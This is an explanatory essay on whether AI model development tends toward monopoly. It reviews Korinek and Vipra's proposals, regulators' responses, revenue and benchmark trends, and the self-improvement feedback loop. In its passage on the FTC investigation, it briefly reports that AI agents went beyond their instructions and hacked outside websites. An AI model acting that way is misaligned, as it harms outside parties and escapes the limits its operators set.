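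In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib argue that utility-style price and quality regulation would suit AI badly even if AI were a natural monopoly. Their reason is that leading experts disagree about how to improve the technology, so several companies need to try different approaches. The resulting discoveries can be worth more than the duplicated spending.

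They also draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to argue that some market power encourages innovation. A company that can earn high profits for a while has a reason to invest, and competitors close behind give it a reason to keep improving. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the best response to an AI monopoly might be "nothing, at least for now".

Goldstein and Salib's argument is a serious objection to price caps, since a regulator that misjudged the necessary profit could discourage research. It is much weaker against Vipra and Korinek's other concerns. Goldstein and Salib deliberately set aside chips, cloud computing and vertical integration, and a market that innovates rapidly could still leave many industries exposed to the failure of one model.

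### What remained in the 2024 paper

Korinek and Vipra dropped much of the utility-style regulation when they rewrote the paper. The table compares their main proposals.

| Proposal in 2023 | Problem it addressed | In *Concentrating Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Closer merger scrutiny | Purchases of rivals or suppliers | Kept |
| Oversight of exclusive contracts and early access | Favoured partners | Kept |
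| Regular collection of cost data | Predatory pricing | Dropped |
| Data silos | Data advantages of large groups | Kept |
| Limits on non-compete clauses | Barriers to hiring | Dropped |
| Break-ups | Persistent market power | Dropped |
| Operating licences and safety audits | Unsafe or poor service | Dropped |
| Price or revenue caps | Monopoly prices | Dropped |
| Interoperability | Difficulty of switching | Kept, as common technical standards |
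| Non-discriminatory access | Exclusion of customers | Kept |
| Required safety spending | Economy-wide failures | Dropped |
| Equal sectoral law for AI and people | Lower service standards | Kept |

The wording also became more cautious. In 2023 they wrote that antitrust regulators "should pay keen attention" to acquisitions by AI developers, and in 2024 that regulators "may want to" do so. They still warned of regulatory capture and a single point of failure in the draft they presented in April 2024, according to *AI monopolies*, a summary by Economic Policy, which later published the paper. *Concentrating Intelligence* has no section on either danger.

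The remaining proposals suit a market that is still competitive, but they would do little to control a monopolist's prices or safety standards. This is hard to reconcile with the warning that governments may have to sacrifice competition for safety. A government that allowed only one or two developers would have a greater need for the licences, audits and price rules that the paper no longer proposes.

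### What authorities have done

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US Department of Justice, Britain's competition authority and the EU's competition commissioner issued a joint statement on AI. According to Korinek and Vipra, the regulators raised concerns about concentrated control of inputs, the extension of existing market power into AI, and partnerships that might reduce competition. These concerns overlap closely with those about vertical integration in the 2023 paper.

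The FTC had already begun to study the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. It put the total investment in them at more than $20 billion, and noted that all three cloud companies also developed their own AI. Its staff published their findings in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of revenue and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers also had to spend large sums on their partners' cloud services, as Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* explains, so part of an investment could return to the investor as sales.

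The staff report confirmed that the contracts gave cloud companies influence over developers, but it did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

The exclusive arrangement that Vipra and Korinek criticised has since ended. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, also became non-exclusive. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder, and OpenAI's products will normally appear first on Microsoft's cloud.

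OpenAI had a commercial reason to seek the change. Its chief revenue officer had complained in a memo that the partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. OpenAI also made Amazon the only outside cloud distributor of its business platform, Frontier. Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded its cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI now depends less on one cloud company, but large investments and cloud purchases still tie it to its suppliers.

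The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes access and interoperability duties on large online platforms designated as gatekeepers. Korinek and Vipra thought these duties could suit large AI developers, but doubted that the law would apply to them in time, because a company must meet the criteria for three years before it is designated.

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed a new investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The investigation had been under way for months, according to the Associated Press. In recent months, AI companies had disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency was expected to demand information from the companies within weeks. Because the investigation concerns dangers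 to consumers, it is closer to Vipra and Korinek's proposals on safety and service quality than to those on market structure.

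## How the authors revised the argument and how it has held up

Vipra and Korinek revised their account twice in just over a year as the market changed. In 2023 they described one clear leader. In April 2024 they presented a new draft, under the same title, to a panel of the journal *Economic Policy*, and this one described two. They ranked developers by MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 90.1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra 90.0, while the third-ranked developer, Mistral of France, scored 81.2. They thought it was unclear whether any other developer would catch up with the top two.

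In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers whose models had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. Korinek had counted 14 a month earlier in INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary for general readers.

Their new ranking came from LMSYS, which asks users to compare two models' answers to the same request. It converts the votes into Elo scores, a system devised for chess. If model A's score is Δ points above model B's, the chance that users prefer A's answer is

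P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

OpenAI's best model had 1340 points and Google's had 1303. With a 37-point gap, users would prefer OpenAI's answer 55.3% of the time and Google's almost 45% of the time. The fourth-placed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would still win 42% of its comparisons with the leader. The original GPT-4, at 1186 points, would win only 29%.

Korinek and Vipra concluded that the leading models were close substitutes. User votes are better evidence for this in everyday conversation than in difficult work, where users may not be able to tell which answer is right. Korinek similarly said that three Chinese models in the top ten may have ranked highly because their developers had optimised them for chat, according to notes on his November 2024 talk, Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*. But MMLU scores had also bunched together, so the switch in rankings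 doesn't explain the change.

Prices had also fallen. In less than 20 months, OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4 and cut the price of a given amount of output by 92%. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, reached the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took its rise as a sign that the market was contestable for anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". That is much weaker than Baumol's condition, which xAI's entry did not meet because Musk could not have recovered the cost of training if the model had failed.

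Spending was far more concentrated than ability. ChatGPT received 39% of the money spent on generative AI in 2023, and Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, received another 30%. Google had 7%. However, the combined 69% share dates from the end of 2023, before most rivals had caught up, so it is too early to reflect how customers responded to those rivals. It also leaves out Meta's Llama models, which were free.

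### Rising costs in a growing market

Korinek and Vipra wrote that there would be little reason to worry about concentration if competition stayed as fierce as it was. They doubted that it would, because the investment needed for a frontier model was rising quickly, so a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers. The market was growing too, and they did not predict whether it would grow faster than the required investment.

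In the earlier example of quantity competition, the limit on the number of companies, √(S/F), rises if customers' annual spending S grows faster than each company's annual frontier cost F, and falls if it grows more slowly. With S at $100 billion and F at $4 billion, the limit was five companies. If F quadruples, the limit falls to three if S doubles but rises to seven if S grows eightfold.

Revenue has recently grown faster than training costs. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Their combined revenue grew five- to sixfold. If S grew 5.5-fold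 and F grew 3.5-fold, which is Epoch AI's estimate for training costs, √(S/F) would rise by about 25%, enough to raise the limit from five companies to six.

This test is rough because it covers only two companies in the market and training runs are only part of F. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, so the trend could reverse.

The same figures show that OpenAI has lost its lead in revenue. A year earlier, it had earned more than twice as much as Anthropic. Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

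### Low prices and the risk of a shake-out

In both 2024 versions, the authors thought that competition was close to the Bertrand case, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. Such prices benefit customers but leave nothing to pay for research. A company can charge them only as long as investors fund the research, and investors may do so because they expect high profits once rivals have left.

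Korinek and Vipra saw a precedent in digital platforms, where many companies entered and lost money for years before only one or a few survived. Fierce price competition in AI could therefore be an early stage of concentration. It could also last if the companies' costs fall as quickly as their prices.

Some developers had already given up their independence. Inflection AI ranked fourth in the panel draft's table, but in March 2024, before the panel met, Microsoft hired its co-founders and most of its staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra thought rising investment requirements were an important factor in all three deals. Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI had declared bankruptcy, but the company had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

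The leading companies now differ greatly in how much they depend on investors. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about 3% of its revenue. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. OpenAI would have to cut its spending sharply if investors stopped funding it, while Anthropic is close to covering its costs. Anthropic's prices don't look like Bertrand prices, since in 2025 it kept about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that served its customers.

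### Who leads in late 2026

More developers have entered the market than left it. According to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Eight developers offered the best model available at its price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months. Some of the eight make cheap, weaker models, so not all of them are at the frontier of capability.

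The firm Artificial Analysis combines several capability tests into an Intelligence Index. The table shows the best score for each of the top three developers at four points in 2026. The January scores come from The Decoder.

| Month (index version) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (4.0) | OpenAI, 50 | Anthropic, 49 | Google, 48 |
| September (4.3) | Anthropic and OpenAI, 53 | – | Meta, 48 |
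| October (5) | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI, 57 | Google, 50 |
| November (5) | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI, 62 | Google, 60 |

Scores from different versions are not comparable, and the gaps between models also depend on which tests are used. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put OpenAI's new model five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. After the firm changed its tests, it gave the two models equal scores.

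Leads have not lasted long. In June, Anthropic was nearly five points ahead of every other developer (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but by mid-July OpenAI was within one point and the Chinese developer Moonshot within three (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google fell to seventh in the September 4 ranking (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It was third again by October and gained another ten points in the next three weeks with Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

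Even so, the top of the market is less crowded than the 2024 count of 16 developers suggests, because that count used a model released 20 months earlier as its threshold. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places in October 2026. This is closer to the panel draft, which described two leaders.

The OECD estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. It warns that the cost of a finished task may still rise, because agents use many more tokens. New models can also be expensive. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it charged 20% less for Astra's successor eleven weeks later. In the meantime, it halved the price of its Sol model and replaced it with a better one after a week, as described in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

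Models with similar scores still differ widely in price. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, but Sol cost about an eighth as much per task. If customers regarded the two as interchangeable, few would pay for Opus. Anthropic's revenue suggests that many customers value differences that a combined score understates.

### Forces that could tip the market

A market tips when competition among several companies leaves one or a few of them dominant. Korinek and Vipra identify four forces that caused tipping among digital platforms and ask whether each applies to AI.

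Economies of scale and scope are as important for foundation models as for platforms. This is the claim Korinek and Vipra support best, with evidence on training costs and the range of work one model can do. Network effects are much weaker, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT.

Korinek and Vipra think the data feedback loop between a popular model and its users helps improve the model, but is not the main source of improvement. They cite Gans's point that the loop does not guarantee dominance.

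The last force is inertia, the tendency of users to stay with the product they know. Korinek and Vipra write that it makes a rival's task "vastly more difficult", but give no evidence about users of AI. Anthropic's rise shows that OpenAI's early lead did not secure later business, but it doesn't show that users switch easily, because Anthropic may have grown mainly by winning customers new to the market.

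Korinek and Vipra suggest remedies for the last two forces. Governments could create public datasets for training and in some cases require companies to share data, although this may conflict with privacy law. Common technical interfaces would let business customers change models without rebuilding their software. Flat monthly subscriptions often discourage individuals from paying for a second service, but an aggregator could offer several companies' models for one fee.

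### The intelligence feedback loop

The panel draft mentioned self-improving AI only in a footnote, where Vipra and Korinek wrote that a developer whose model could improve itself without human help might pull ever further ahead of its rivals and become a large monopoly. They added that a non-profit with such a model might use it for social welfare. *Concentrating Intelligence* moves the idea into the main argument and drops the remark about non-profits. By then OpenAI had committed to a restructuring that would leave its non-profit with a minority stake.

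The revised argument starts from the fact that AI developers use their own models for programming and other research work. The developer with the best internal model can therefore build the next one faster, and use that model to build the one after it, even if no model can improve itself unaided. If progress does not become too difficult too quickly, the leader gets further ahead until it can dominate the market.

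Korinek and Vipra's evidence was that AI generated more than a quarter of the new code at Google. This shows the tools were widely used, but not how much they sped up research or whether they helped Google gain on its competitors.

A numerical example, not from either paper, shows why the condition about research difficulty matters. Suppose two developers double their models' capability every six months, and the follower is six months behind. If the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, a year later they are at 8 and 4. The gap has grown from 1 to 4, although the follower is still six months behind. If research instead gets harder fast enough to cancel out the help from better models, so that each developer gains 1 every six months, they are at 4 and 3 after a year, and the gap is still 1.

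The loop can therefore widen the gap in capability without lengthening the follower's delay. Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind, and that steady lag could hide a widening gap. The delay would grow only if the leader had another advantage, such as more revenue to spend on compute. It could shrink if followers learned from the leader's published models or used them in their own research.

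There is now stronger evidence that AI can speed up AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended research tasks, which a fixed coding agent then ran. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But Anthropic sells access to Opus 5.5, so any advantage it gives in research may not be confined to Anthropic.

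The loop favours one company most when others can't use its best model. Leading developers do have such models. In October 2026, an internal version of Claude found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard some logic problems are, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The New York Times reported that OpenAI released its own AI-generated refutation the same month. One shared result is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that either company's internal models were far ahead of the other's.

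Public rankings don't settle the question either, because they cover only released models. So far, the leader in these rankings has changed repeatedly, developers that fell behind have recovered quickly, and no lead has kept growing. The OECD lists self-improvement among the forces that may strengthen an early leader, but it does not test this.

Korinek's more recent statements are more about the size of the effect than about who would benefit. According to Cole, he said in September 2026 that fully automated AI research could lead to "a really significant growth explosion within as little as three years". Such growth could enrich one developer or several, depending on how many had automated their research by then.

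Korinek and Vipra propose to counter the feedback loop by making developers share research results and giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' best tools. Quick access would address the cause directly, because the leader's advantage comes from the period when only its own staff can use a model. Mandatory sharing would also help rivals, but it could reduce the incentive to make discoveries. Both measures could spread dangerous capabilities, and Korinek and Vipra make them conditional on safety.

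Anthropic is trying a different approach. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait slows the loop without giving anyone else access to the model. It is voluntary and experimental, and two weeks is short compared with the months that often separate competing developers.

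### From market dominance to political power

Korinek and Vipra also warn that concentration could produce an "unprecedented accumulation of power" if AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform any cognitive task a person can. The market for such a system would be the whole economy, and they expect control of it to bring social and political influence worldwide. They acknowledge that this scenario is speculative.

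They assert this step without explaining how it would happen. In the panel draft they had warned of one route, regulatory capture, and Economic Policy highlighted the warning, but they do not develop it in the rewritten paper. A government might come to depend on a company's models for its own work, or fear losing them to another country. But governments control licences, taxes and access to energy, so an economically dominant company would not necessarily be beyond their reach.

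In his November 2024 talk, Korinek suggested that AI developers might not capture much of the gains from AGI, and that large profits would go to the suppliers of computing power. By his figures, Nvidia then had 92% of the market for computing power and a gross profit margin of 75%. If most of the wealth went to chip suppliers, keeping the market for models competitive would do little to prevent that wealth from concentrating.

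Developers could gain power without a monopoly if each kept its best model for selected customers. The OECD warns that this could favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. A bank without access to the best models might be unable to match its rivals, even if many developers were competing to sell it weaker ones.
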